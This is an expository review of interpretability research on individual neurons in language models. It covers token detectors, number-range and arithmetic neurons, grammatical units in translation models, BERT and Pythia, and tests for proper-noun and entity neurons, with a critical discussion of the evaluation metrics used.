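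Previous-token neurons can be mistaken for neurons that respond to a grammatical category. A neuron that fired on any token after "Mr." would fire almost entirely on names, so it would have high precision as a proper-noun neuron even if it carried no information about the name itself. Testing it on names that don't follow "Mr." would reveal the mistake, because its recall would be low.

### Why detect a token that the embedding already identifies?

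The most common type of neuron in the GPT-2 study detects the input token, which is odd because the token's embedding already identifies it.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that embeddings are too small to hold all the information the model needs about each token, and that the neurons form an "extended" embedding with higher capacity. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 1,024 embedding dimensions. At most 1,024 vectors can be at right angles to one another in that space, so the embeddings have to overlap, and a dot product that is high for "school" will also be somewhat high for other tokens. A neuron with a negative bias can remove this interference, as in the circle construction for superposition, and then output a vector for "school" and almost no other token.

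There is another possible reason in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score predictions. Suppose that nothing changed the embedding e_t of the current token t on its way through the model. Ignoring normalization and position, the score for s as the next token would be

score(s after t) = e_t · e_s

This score has two defects. It tends to be high when s is t itself, so the model would often predict that a word repeats. It is also symmetric, so "weather" would raise the score of "patterns" as much as "patterns" would raise the score of "weather". A neuron has separate input and output weights, so it can detect "weather", promote "patterns" and suppress "weather", as the OPT detectors in the table do.

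Neither argument explains why a word should have several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues list five possibilities:

- Training penalizes large weights, which may favour spreading a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout, the random removal of values during training, may encourage spare copies, although these models apply it to the MLP's output and not to individual neurons.
- Some duplicates may be leftovers from earlier in training.
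- Duplicates may agree on common triggers but also respond to different rare ones.
- Several imperfect detectors of the same feature may give a more reliable result together.

The researchers compared weights and found very few exact copies, which they take as support for the last two explanations. If duplicates do differ in their rare triggers, some neurons that seem to respond only to one word are really polysemantic, and showing this would require a larger sample of text.

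### Is it a number, or a number in a certain range?

There is much less evidence for neurons that respond to numbers in general, and only to numbers, than for neurons that distinguish some numbers from others. Gurnee and colleagues tested GPT-2 neurons for "contains a digit", but their text describes none that fires on numbers in general. They identified the year neurons described earlier by their effect on the prediction of the next token, which does not show that those neurons fire on years.

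Newer studies have measured how neurons' activation varies with a number's value. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, gave 17 models from five families the prompt "The number is n", with n running from 1 to 40, and recorded MLP activations at the number. In every model they found neurons whose activation varied strongly with n. They chose the best neuron in each model using some of the numbers and tested it on the rest, where the correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across models.

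A neuron whose activation keeps rising as n grows responds to magnitude but has no preferred range. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by correlation with n, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rose or fell. A neuron that fired on every number from 15 to 26 and on no others would have a correlation of exactly zero, because its range is centred on the middle of the test set. To find neurons with a preferred range, the researchers also ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted their activations, since a quadratic curve can have a peak.

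With this method, they found neurons with a bell-shaped response in every model. Among the 30 best-fitting neurons, the share with such a response ranged from zero in several models, mostly from the Qwen family, to 43% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These percentages depend on how much better the curve has to fit than a straight line, but whether neurons with bell-shaped responses exist depends little on that threshold.

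Some neurons in some models respond to a number's value and not only to its spelling. Wu and colleagues tested this by writing numbers as words, because a neuron that peaks at 18 might only be responding to a few number tokens with similar embeddings. If a neuron responds to the value, its activations for "sixteen", "seventeen" and "eighteen" should follow the same curve as for "16", "17" and "18". For one bell-shaped neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which peaks near 18, the two curves had a correlation of 0.96. Bell-shaped neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models averaged 0.59 to 0.70, modestly above the 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In Qwen models, the averages for bell-shaped neurons ranged from 0.01 to 0.64, and most were below 0.55.

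Every prompt in this experiment contained a number, so the experiment could not test whether a neuron responds only to numbers. A neuron that peaks at 18 could also fire on "Paris" or on commas without lowering its score.

### Number ranges in arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neurons for number ranges in arithmetic problems. They gave four models, including Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and recorded activations at the equals sign, where the model has to predict the answer. The neurons fire on the equals sign, but their activation depends on the numbers in the problem. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires just before the answer in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and its output weights make the tokens for those answers more likely. This doesn't show whether the neuron also fires on the numbers themselves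 in ordinary text.

Nikankin and colleagues identified the important neurons by replacing each neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measuring how the probability of the correct answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. The researchers then compared these neurons with a list of patterns, including a number within a range, a particular remainder (such as an even first number), a pattern of digits, and two identical numbers. They labelled a neuron with a pattern if the overlap between the problems that activated it most and those that fitted the pattern met a threshold of 0.6. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the important neurons in the middle and later layers received at least one label.

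That threshold is much lower than the 95% required of OPT's token detectors, and a long list gives each neuron many chances to match something. To assign the labels for answers, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation on each problem by its effect on the score of the correct answer. Even a neuron that fired equally on every problem could therefore receive the label "answer in this range" if it promoted the tokens from 150 to 180.

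An ablation gives the labels some independent support. For each pattern, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons with that label to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the pattern and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the fitting problems, and by less on the others. They attribute the remaining accuracy to neurons with other labels, since several kinds of neuron each contribute a little to each answer, and to neurons that do not fire on some of the problems that fit their label.

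Some neurons that seem to respond to a range of numbers may instead respond to particular digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) raises this possibility after plotting the activations of Llama 3 8B neurons against individual digits. Answers from 200 to 290 all have the hundreds digit 2, and a remainder of 4 after division by 5 means that the last digit is 4 or 9. The plots include neurons that respond to specific digits, but the paper presents the wider claim about range neurons as a hypothesis. The neuron for 150 to 180 does not fit the simplest version of this hypothesis, because a neuron that used only the tens digit would also fire for answers from 250 to 280. A range such as 190 to 210 would be a good test, since the hundreds digit changes within it. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read one digit at a time might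 work differently.

Some arithmetic neurons are important whether a problem is written as an equation, Python code or a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations in each format. They ranked neurons separately for each format by their effect on the answer and kept those that were important in all three. The overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the shared neurons' activations with their averages quickly degraded performance, while doing this to the same number of random neurons had little effect.

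Naganna and colleagues then labelled the shared neurons using the earlier method. The table shows how many of these neurons have each of the five most common labels for addition in Llama 3 8B. A neuron can have several labels.

| Label | Equations | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern in the answer | 808 | 800 | 758 |
| Remainder of the answer | 596 | 606 | 558 |
| Range of the answer | 387 | 389 | 411 |
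| Digit pattern in an input number | 222 | 226 | 292 |
| Range of an input number | 167 | 96 | 175 |

Labels for ranges are less common than labels for digit patterns, and labels for the answer, which depend partly on output weights, are much more common than labels for the input numbers. The totals are similar across formats, but many individual neurons have different labels in different formats. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, compared with between 20% and 25% for the other three operations. The partial overlap between labels was well above chance. Still, the evidence that the same neurons matter in every format is stronger than the evidence that each one always responds to the same category of numbers.

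## Which neurons respond to parts of speech and grammatical forms?

Spelling fully determines some grammatical categories but only partly determines others. "Activities" is always a plural noun, but "states" is a plural noun in "member states" and a verb in "the report states". A neuron that fires on "activities" might be detecting the word, its ending or its grammatical number, and researchers can tell these possibilities apart only by testing words like "states". The evidence on grammar comes from three kinds of model, which differ in how much of a word's spelling they receive.

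### Number, tense and gender in translation models

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) contains an early catalogue of units that respond to grammar. The researchers trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models for each language, and the other three copied English sentences. The researchers examined the 500 units in the top layer of each model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The models built each word's vector from its characters, so they had direct access to endings such as "-ed" and "-s", unlike a transformer that receives token IDs.

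Bau and colleagues ranked units by their highest correlation with any unit in any other model, which requires no labels. They then tagged the test text with spaCy and measured how well single units predicted the tags. The table lists some of the 20 highest-ranked units in one English–Spanish model. The last column is a variance reduction like the one defined earlier, but with a separate group for each word instead of one group for words in the category and one for all others.

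| What the unit tracks | F1 | Variance explained by the word |
|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0.87 | 84% |
| Adjectives | 0.56 | 87% |
| Gender of the noun's Spanish translation | not given | 80% |
| A verb and its auxiliaries | not given | 39% |
| Position within a noun phrase | 0.66 for first words, 0.72 for later words | 30% |

The plural unit has by far the best score. The word alone explains 84% of the unit's variance, which is compatible with it being a plural detector. The figure for a perfect plural detector would be close to 100%, because most nouns show their number in their form. The 84% is also inflated, because a word that occurs only once in the test text has no variance of its own and so counts as fully explained. Since the word alone explains so much, the unit's high score is weak evidence that it is sensitive to context. A unit that had learned a list of plural nouns word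 by word could score about as well.

The last two units in the table depend much more on context. The noun-phrase unit is positive on the first word of a phrase and negative on the rest, so "Regional" gets a negative value in "the Regional Service Centre" because "the" came before it. The unit classified words as first in a phrase, later in a phrase or outside one with 79% accuracy. Bau and colleagues found a comparable unit in all 15 translation models, with accuracies from 64% to 79%, but they don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common label. The verb unit fires on whole groups such as "has been published", which include words that the Pythia study would tag separately as AUX and VERB.

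Bau and colleagues' best-known tense unit comes from an English–Arabic model and has an F1 of only 0.56. It is positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". It is also negative on "held", so it does more than detect the ending "-ed". But it is weakly positive on nouns such as "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "-s", like the verb "recalls". Bau and colleagues take the response to "held" as a sign that the unit uses context, but it could equally reflect a learned fact about that word. A better test would be a verb such as "put" or "cut", whose past and present forms are identical.

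### How the training task shapes the units

Because the 18 models differ in target language, comparing their tense units gives some idea of why such units develop. Bau and colleagues looked in every other model for the unit that correlated most strongly with the English–Arabic tense unit. The table omits the sign of the correlation, which is arbitrary.

| Target language | Correlation in each model | Average |
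|---|---|---|
| Arabic (two other models) | 0.66, 0.57 | 0.62 |
| French | 0.69, 0.58, 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Russian | 0.50, 0.39, 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Chinese | 0.51, 0.30, 0.18 | 0.33 |
| English (copying only) | 0.33, 0.19, 0.03 | 0.18 |

All the matching units in the translation models were among their model's five best predictors of tense, and most were the single best predictor. The copying models had much weaker matches. A model can copy "published" without representing its tense, but it has to choose a verb form to translate the word into Arabic. Bau and colleagues make a similar argument about Chinese, which does not usually mark tense, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Chinese average is only slightly below the Spanish one, and the three models for each language differ widely from one another.

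The gender unit is a clearer example. English nouns have no grammatical gender, and nothing in the spelling of "islands" indicates that its Spanish translation is feminine. Yet the unit is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures", which have feminine translations, and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects", which have masculine ones. The model can only have learned this category noun by noun, from the translations. English grammars don't include the category, so researchers who test only the standard labels for English would miss it.

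### Sets of coordinates in BERT and its relatives

Durrani and colleagues asked how many neurons a probe needs to recover a whole set of grammatical labels. They compared four models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words; XLNet, a transformer of the same size trained to predict words in varying orders; ELMo, a recurrent model; and T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo. Their "neurons" are coordinates of layer outputs, pooled over all layers, not MLP neurons. For words split into several pieces, they used only the vector at the last piece, which avoids tagging fragments such as "Har".

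The probes predicted four sets of labels in English text. Part-of-speech tags and semantic tags (such as "organization") describe single words. Chunk labels mark where simple phrases begin and continue. Supertags describe how a word combines with its neighbours (for example, as a verb that needs an object) and come close to a full grammatical analysis. The table shows how many coordinates were enough for a retrained probe to come within about half a percentage point of its accuracy with all coordinates.

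| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Part-of-speech tags (44 labels) | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags (73 labels) | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunk labels (22 labels) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| Supertags (1,272 labels) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that probes need more coordinates to predict syntax than to predict the properties of single words. Their best evidence is that the probes needed two to three times as many coordinates for chunk labels as for part-of-speech tags, even though there are half as many chunk labels. The supertagging result is harder to interpret. Supertagging required the most coordinates in total, but it has nearly 30 times as many labels as part-of-speech tagging, so in BERT the probe used little more than one coordinate per label.

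The exact counts mean little, partly because the researchers added coordinates in steps of 1% of the model. This is why BERT and XLNet so often have the same round number. The counts also depend heavily on the loss allowed. When Durrani and colleagues allowed about two points instead of half a point, part-of-speech tagging in BERT needed 250 coordinates instead of 400, and supertagging in T-ELMo needed 716 instead of 2,365. Much of each set therefore corrects a small number of difficult cases.

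In BERT, choosing top-ranked coordinates instead of random ones helped much less for supertags than for part-of-speech tags. With only the top-ranked fifth of coordinates, and no retraining, the probe tagged parts of speech with 90% accuracy, compared with 28% for a random fifth. For supertags, accuracy was 75% with the top fifth, 71% with a random fifth and 59% with the bottom fifth. The supertagging gap between the top and random fifths was also small in T-ELMo (71% and 68%), but it was wider in XLNet (76% and 64%) and much wider in ELMo (68% and 41%).

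The top coordinates for part-of-speech tags were mostly in the lower layers of XLNet and T-ELMo, and those for supertags were higher up. In BERT they were spread over all layers for both tasks, although the final layers had the largest share for supertags. Location also varied by tag, and in all four models the coordinates for adjectives were concentrated at or near the bottom and those for foreign words at or near the top. This suggests that searching a single layer for grammatical neurons could find the neurons for some tags and miss those for others.

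XLNet needed about as many coordinates in total as the other models but far fewer for each tag, so its tags must have shared fewer of them. This is closer to what one would expect from a model with dedicated grammatical units. But the evidence consists of probe weights, which can be large for a coordinate that is active mainly outside the category.

### Verb neurons in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons in the strict sense, rather than layer outputs, in Pythia. They tested 67 grammatical labels on about 281,000 tokens of English: 16 part-of-speech tags, 29 dependency labels and 22 labels for word forms. Dependency labels describe a word's role in its sentence. "Dogs" is the subject of "dogs chase cats" and the object of "cats chase dogs", so a neuron that responds to subjects has to use context. Some word-form labels, by contrast, apply to only a few words. Among English pronouns,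 second person covers little more than "you" and "your", so a neuron that detects these words would score well on that label without representing grammatical person.

A search for passive verbs led researchers to neuron 8915 in layer 8 of the largest model. The neuron fires on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun. It would fire on "written" and probably on "by" in "the letter was written by Maria", and on "written" in "a letter written in haste". It therefore has high recall but low precision for passives. A label such as "past participle in or near a passive-like construction" would fit it better, but no standard tag set includes one.

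The second, number 7566 in layer 9, came from a search for verbs and has the opposite profile. Almost everything it fires on is a verb, especially infinitives. But its misses follow grammatical lines, as it does not fire on passive verbs, verb forms used as adjectives, plural verbs at the root of a sentence, or some past participles. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model need not divide language into the categories familiar to people.

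An F1 score can hide a gap of this kind. A neuron with 98% precision that fires on only 70% of verbs has an F1 of about 0.82. Gurnee and colleagues report an average of 0.83 for the best single neurons across all their features, fewer than half of which are grammatical. Many of those neurons could therefore cover most of a category but miss a whole subclass.

Even small models seem to represent grammar in this way. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that used between 1 and 256 neurons on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, but the number for part-of-speech tags changed surprisingly little. They suggest that models learn the most useful features first, and that parts of speech are useful enough for even the smallest model to have learned them. They also describe how a larger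 model can replace one broad neuron with several narrow ones, which spreads a feature across more neurons. The result for parts of speech is an average over 16 tags, so some tags may have become more concentrated while others split.

A probe on all neurons could tell whether a token had a particular prefix or suffix, but small sets of neurons did so less accurately. This was one of the few negative results in the study. It makes it less likely that grammatical neurons in Pythia merely detect an ending, as the LSTM tense unit partly seems to do. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suffix neurons are unnecessary because the token's embedding already contains the information. That explanation is doubtful because it would also rule out neurons for individual words, and OPT and GPT-2 have many of those.

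### Plurals across model types

Among grammatical categories, plural nouns have the most consistent evidence. The later GPT-2 study also found neurons for them, as well as for negation and verb forms. Unlike the translation models, GPT-2 has no direct access to the final "-s". Finding plural neurons in two such different designs suggests that grammatical number is useful enough for many models to represent it compactly.

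A neuron's response to negation is weaker evidence that it detects a grammatical category, because English expresses negation mostly with a few words such as "not", "no" and "never". In most text, a neuron that detected only those words would look the same as one that detected negation. Responses to verb forms are intermediate evidence, since many forms are regular but some, such as "put", are ambiguous without context.

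These studies of LSTMs, BERT, Pythia and GPT-2 all used English text, and none tested a gated MLP, the design of many newer models. Antverg and Belinkov's experiments on multilingual BERT covered nine languages, but they ranked layer coordinates and did not measure how exclusively each coordinate responded to a category. Arora and colleagues' 2026 work on subject–verb agreement adds evidence that small groups of MLP neurons encode grammatical number, but it also does not report precision and recall for each neuron. Plurals are also relatively easy to identify in English, where nouns have two forms. A Russian noun ending combines number with case and often gender, so a Russian plural neuron would have to respond to many different endings.

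### Do small classes of words need fewer neurons?

Closed classes of words, such as articles and prepositions, rarely gain new members, while open classes, such as nouns and verbs, gain them regularly. Durrani and colleagues conclude that closed classes take fewer neurons to recognize than nouns and adjectives. They attribute this to ambiguity, since many nouns and adjectives have several meanings, while a probe can recognize a closed-class word without context.

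Their examples don't quite match the claim. The two tags they name as concentrated are interjections and "to", not articles, and grammars usually count interjections as an open class. The examples also differ from each other in more than one way, as the table shows. Its middle columns roughly describe newspaper English, the usual source of Penn Treebank tagging data.

| Tag | Different words | Frequency | Coordinates |
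|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | One | High | Few |
| Interjections | Some | Very low | Few |
| Plural proper nouns | Many | Low | Many |
| Nouns in general | Very many | High | Many |

Frequency could explain part of the pattern because of the penalty on the probe's weights. A weight survives only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty it adds. A tag that occurs only a handful of times contributes almost nothing to the total error, so few of its weights can survive, and the tag will look concentrated in a few coordinates however the model represents it. Besides interjections, Durrani and colleagues found few coordinates for comparisons such as "as tall as you" and for the continuation of a multi-word particle, both of which are rare.

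However, frequency can't be the whole explanation. "To" is one of the most common words in English, yet the probe needed few coordinates to identify it, while plural proper nouns are uncommon and needed more. The number of different words in each tag fits both results. The Penn Treebank gives "to" its own tag, whether it is a preposition or part of an infinitive, so the probe only has to recognize one word. The tag for plural proper nouns covers thousands of words. But the probe also has to separate plural proper nouns from two similar tags, singular proper nouns and plural common nouns. A tag may therefore need many coordinates because similar tags exist, rather than because it covers many words.

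Among the top units in the English–Spanish translation model, Bau and colleagues list one that responds to "a", "an" and "one", and two that possibly respond to determiners such as "the" and "this". This suggests that a small word class can have several units, each responding to some of its words. When the researchers ranked directions (mixtures of many units) instead of single units, the second-ranked direction detected "the". They infer that information about which word is current is often spread over several units.

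A researcher could separate the explanations by making the classes more alike. One test would be to take a single noun, such as "company", keep as many examples of it as of "to", and count how many coordinates a probe needs to recognize it. If the count were as low as for "to", the number of different words would explain the contrast, and the distinction between open and closed classes would not be needed. To test frequency, the researcher could reduce the number of nouns in the training data until they were as rare as interjections.

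A single neuron that identifies a closed class of words may not be responding to grammar. The Penn Treebank has a tag for the word "to" alone, so a neuron that detects that word matches the tag perfectly. OPT has thousands of neurons that detect between one and five tokens, but no such neuron could cover all nouns. A single neuron with high precision and recall for an open class, tested on words that were not used to select it, would be much stronger evidence that the model represents the category itself.

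## Are there neurons for proper nouns?

Proper nouns are harder to test than plurals, because in English nearly all of them also begin with a capital letter. A neuron whose strongest examples are all names could be detecting any of four things:

- the grammatical class, in which case it should also fire on names the model has never seen
- capital letters, whatever the word
- a type of name, such as names of people or places
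- one particular entity, such as Barack Obama or Paris

The published evidence is strongest for neurons that respond to a single entity, although it comes mostly from one family of models, and weakest for neurons that respond to proper nouns as a class. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study devoted to a neuron for all proper nouns, though a longer search might find one.

### Evidence for the whole class

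Gurnee and colleagues included the tag PROPN in their search of the Pythia models, so they measured how well single neurons track proper nouns. They plot the best neuron's F1 for each label, but their text gives no score for PROPN and describes no neuron found with it. They also searched for three spelling features: a capital at the start of the token, a capital anywhere in it, and all capitals. Their text does not discuss whether the best neuron for PROPN was also the best for leading capitals, which would be an easy first check on what it responds to.

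None of the grammatical neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe in the text of their GPT-2 study responds to proper nouns.

The probes of Durrani and colleagues needed many coordinates for plural proper nouns and relatively many for organizations. The coordinates for locations were mostly in the lowest layers, and in BERT they were in layer 0, which holds the embeddings. A token's vector there doesn't yet depend on the surrounding words, so the probe probably recognized many places from the word alone. It could do this by learning a list of place names, even if the model had no general category of places.

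It is also unclear how much these BERT results depend on capital letters. Durrani and colleagues say they used the base version of BERT, but not whether it was the cased or uncased form. The uncased form converts all text to lower case before processing it, so its coordinates could not reflect capitals.

Some subsets of proper nouns may be represented by fewer neurons than the whole class. Sajjad and colleagues report that few neurons represent months of the year, and standard tag sets for English treat the names of months as proper nouns. A neuron that fired on exactly the twelve months would have perfect precision as a proper-noun neuron but very low recall.

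A neuron's strongest examples can be misleading. Arora and colleagues label one neuron as firing on the end of a conjoined noun phrase in English, with negative activations on plural forms in other languages. The neuron fires on phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and "Bagby and Nimer", and someone who saw only those phrases would probably call it a surname neuron. Arora and colleagues' label fits their work on subject-verb agreement, because two names joined by "and" take a plural verb. Testing the neuron on "bread and butter" and on "Chen" alone would help to decide between the labels, because a surname neuron should fire on "Chen" but not on "butter".

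Labels such as "proper nouns" also appear on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the internal parts of language models. These labels are weak evidence for proper-noun neurons, because many of them describe features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAE latents) rather than neurons, and a label may have no score for how well it fits.

### How well would a capital-letter detector score?

Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens contains 6,000 proper nouns, all capitalized. Another 5,000 tokens are also capitalized, including "However" at the start of a sentence, the pronoun "I", adjectives such as "French" and ordinary words in headlines. A neuron that fires on all capitalized tokens, and only on those, fires on 11,000 tokens. Its recall for proper nouns is 1, its precision is 6,000/11,000, or 0.55, and its F1 is 0.71. The label "proper noun" would account for 52% of its variance. Its F1 and this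 share of variance are both higher than those of the invented "narrow" neuron discussed earlier, which fired mainly on names.

A neuron that follows a slightly more complex rule could get a higher F1 without detecting names. Suppose that 3,500 of the 5,000 capitalized tokens that aren't names start a sentence, as do 500 of the names. A neuron that fires on capitalized tokens except at the start of a sentence would fire on 5,500 names and 1,500 other tokens, which gives an F1 of 0.85.

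The table compares these two neurons with a good but imperfect name detector, which fires on 5,400 of the 6,000 names and 470 of the 94,000 other tokens. The last column shows the same neurons on a sample in which a fifth of the tokens are proper nouns, which is the average share of positives in the Pythia part-of-speech data.

| Neuron fires on | F1, proper nouns are 6% of sample | F1, 20% |
|---|---|---|
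| Any capital letter | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Capitals except at the start of a sentence | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Names, with some errors | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In the enriched sample, the neuron for capital letters scores only 0.04 below the name detector and well above 0.83, the average for the best single neurons across all the features in the Pythia study. A neuron that responds only to capitals could therefore get a high F1 for PROPN on such data.

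Comparing names only with other capitalized tokens, as described earlier, removes most of this problem. The capital-letter neuron fires on all 6,000 names and all 5,000 other capitalized tokens, so the difference between its two firing rates is zero. The name detector fires on 90% of the names. Even if all 470 of its false positives were capitalized, it would fire on only 9% of the other capitalized tokens, and the difference would be 81 percentage points. F1 is a poor choice for this comparison because the capital-letter neuron would still score 0.71.

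The neuron that doesn't fire at the start of sentences would partly pass this test, because it fires on 92% of the names and 30% of the other capitalized tokens. Mid-sentence capitals are a good proxy for names in English, so a researcher also needs examples of mid-sentence capitals that aren't names and of names without a mid-sentence capital.

Models could plausibly have neurons for such special cases. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model might replace a general neuron for tokens in all capitals with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. It could also have one neuron for capitals that open a sentence and another for capitals elsewhere.

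### Examples that would separate the explanations

The table lists some test tokens and shows whether a perfect detector of each kind should fire on them.

| Test token | Proper nouns | Capital letters | Names of people | Barack Obama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obama" in "met Barack Obama" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Lopez" in "met Maria Lopez" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "lopez" in "met maria lopez" | yes | no | yes | no |
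| "Boston" in "flew to Boston" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "However" at the start of a sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| "Rose" in the headline "How to Prune a Rose" | no | yes | no | no |
| "vard" when "Harvard" is two tokens | yes | no | no | no |
| "Hund" ("dog") in a German sentence | no | yes | no | no |

Writing names in lower case is the most direct test of whether a neuron responds to proper nouns or only to capital letters, but the neuron might stop firing for another reason. Changing the case changes the tokens, and "lopez" may be rarer than "Lopez" or break into more pieces, so the model might no longer recognize the name. A useful control is to convert the whole text to lower case and check whether other grammatical neurons, such as those for plurals, still work.

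When comparing the name "Rose" with the flower "rose", the words that show which is meant have to come first. GPT-2 and Pythia can't use later words, so every neuron has exactly the same activation on "Rose" in "Rose left early" and "Rose petals covered the floor". "I asked Rose" and "I picked a rose" put those words first, but they still differ in capitalization. Headlines remove that difference. "Rose" is capitalized in both "An Interview With Rose" and "How to Prune a Rose", but is a proper noun only in the first.

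If a neuron responds to the later pieces of a name, such as "vard" in "Harvard", it isn't only detecting a capital in the current token. It could still be detecting words that begin with a capital, because an attention block could copy that information from "Har". Testing lowercase "harvard" would help check for this. The same tests work for a surname that splits into several tokens.

German capitalizes all nouns, so capitalization is much weaker evidence that a word is a name. In a German text with 6,000 names and 25,000 other capitalized tokens, the precision of a capital-letter neuron would fall to 0.19 and its F1 to 0.32. A neuron that fired on "Maria" but not on "Hund" would pass this test for a proper-noun neuron. A neuron that fired on neither might still be a proper-noun neuron that works only in English.

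Testing neurons on invented names would address a different problem. A neuron might fire on thousands of names because the model has learned each one separately, much as the translation models might have learned plural nouns word by word. Such a neuron would not fire on "velmira" in "my neighbour velmira said", where only the context shows that the word is a name. If a neuron fired there but not on invented common nouns, that would be the best evidence that it responds to proper nouns as a grammatical class. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test.

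### Neurons for types of name

The GPT-2 study includes three neurons that fire most strongly on tokens for places, one for Canada, one for Japan and one for Latin America. Gurnee and colleagues class them with neurons for topics and contexts, not with grammatical ones, and note that such neurons are much harder to test automatically. They show the three neurons in a figure but give no precision or recall for them in the text. The neurons might also fire less strongly on other words. The Canadian neuron, for example, might respond to anything connected with Canada, not only to place names.

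Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in Pythia that distinguish athletes by sport, such as baseball players from the others. They used 5,000 passages, each ending in the name of an athlete from one of five sports, with no name appearing more than three times. They read the activations only at the surname, to reduce the influence of first names. They found neurons that seemed to respond to each type of athlete, though the names turned out to be only part of what these neurons responded to.

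To check these neurons, they calculated each one's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. The neurons fired on words related to the sport in general, including its players' names, except for the ice hockey player neuron, which seemed to be a neuron for Canada. This could not have been seen in the original data, which contained only athletes' names. The check takes little compute, and someone could apply it to the three place neurons in GPT-2.

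Names can also trigger neurons for languages. One Pythia neuron fires throughout French text, but also on French names in non-French text. A test set of French and Japanese surnames would make it look like a detector for French names, even though it fires mostly on ordinary French words.

These cases suggest that many neurons that fire on a type of name respond to a wider subject associated with those names, but they don't rule out narrower neurons for the names of people, places or companies. To find a neuron for people's names, for example, a researcher would have to compare how it responds to those names, to other words about the same people, and to the names of things that are not people.

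### How a model puts a name together

Most full names take up at least two tokens, and many surnames are split further. The token "Maria" alone doesn't identify a particular person, so a neuron for that person can fire reliably only near the end of the name. Gurnee and colleagues argue that recognizing the name requires the MLP layers, because adding up the embeddings of its tokens could not represent facts about so many people. In their view, the model needs a nonlinear function to detect the combination of tokens and then add the facts associated with it.

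"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" didn't study how models combine the words of a name, but it did study 21 two-word terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. It compared each term with phrases that contained only one of its two words. Many individual neurons in Pythia separated a term from these phrases almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, however, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. In one layer, three neurons that fired on "social security" were unreliable individually, but the sum of their activations separated the term almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

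If early layers combine the tokens of a name in the same way, a neuron for "Michael Jordan" could pass a similar test by firing on the full name but not on "Michael Smith" or "Barbara Jordan". It could still be polysemantic and also fire on a dozen unrelated phrases. A researcher would see this only by recording the neuron's activations on a large amount of ordinary text.

### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a single entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that represents one person or thing. They tested seven models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 200 popular entities from a set of factual questions. The entities were mostly countries, cities, famous people and the titles of films and series. The main results are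 for Qwen2.5-7B.

For each entity, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They took the value that multiplies the output weights, rescaled each neuron by its mean and standard deviation on 399 general prompts, which gives a value z, and ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

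where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if its activation is far from normal and nearly the same in every prompt about the entity. Squaring the mean also allows neurons with strongly negative activations to rank first. The neuron with the highest S in the whole model became the candidate cell for that entity.

The score can be erratic when there are few prompts. A neuron with z values of 20 and 22 on two prompts scores 441, while one with values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800, although it responds far more weakly. Among roughly half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal values by chance. Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes for their prompts in an appendix but also say that they used two prompts per entity to find the neurons. Still, the results look too consistent for chance to explain most of them. For 190 of the 200 entities, the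 neuron that ranked first in Qwen2.5-7B also ranked first after the model was trained further to follow instructions.

More seriously, the score never compares an entity with other names. The general prompts are fragments such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the activations come from their last token, in this case "in". A neuron that fired equally on every name would therefore have a high score for every entity. This did not generally happen, since the 200 entities in the published list have 197 different top neurons. The list is also weak evidence against a very strong and steady proper-noun neuron in this model, because such a neuron should have ranked first for many entities, although it could still have ranked second each time.

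The three neurons that appear twice in the list are informative. Each is the top neuron for a pair of entities whose names have the same last word:

- Madrid and Atlético de Madrid
- Troy and Helen of Troy
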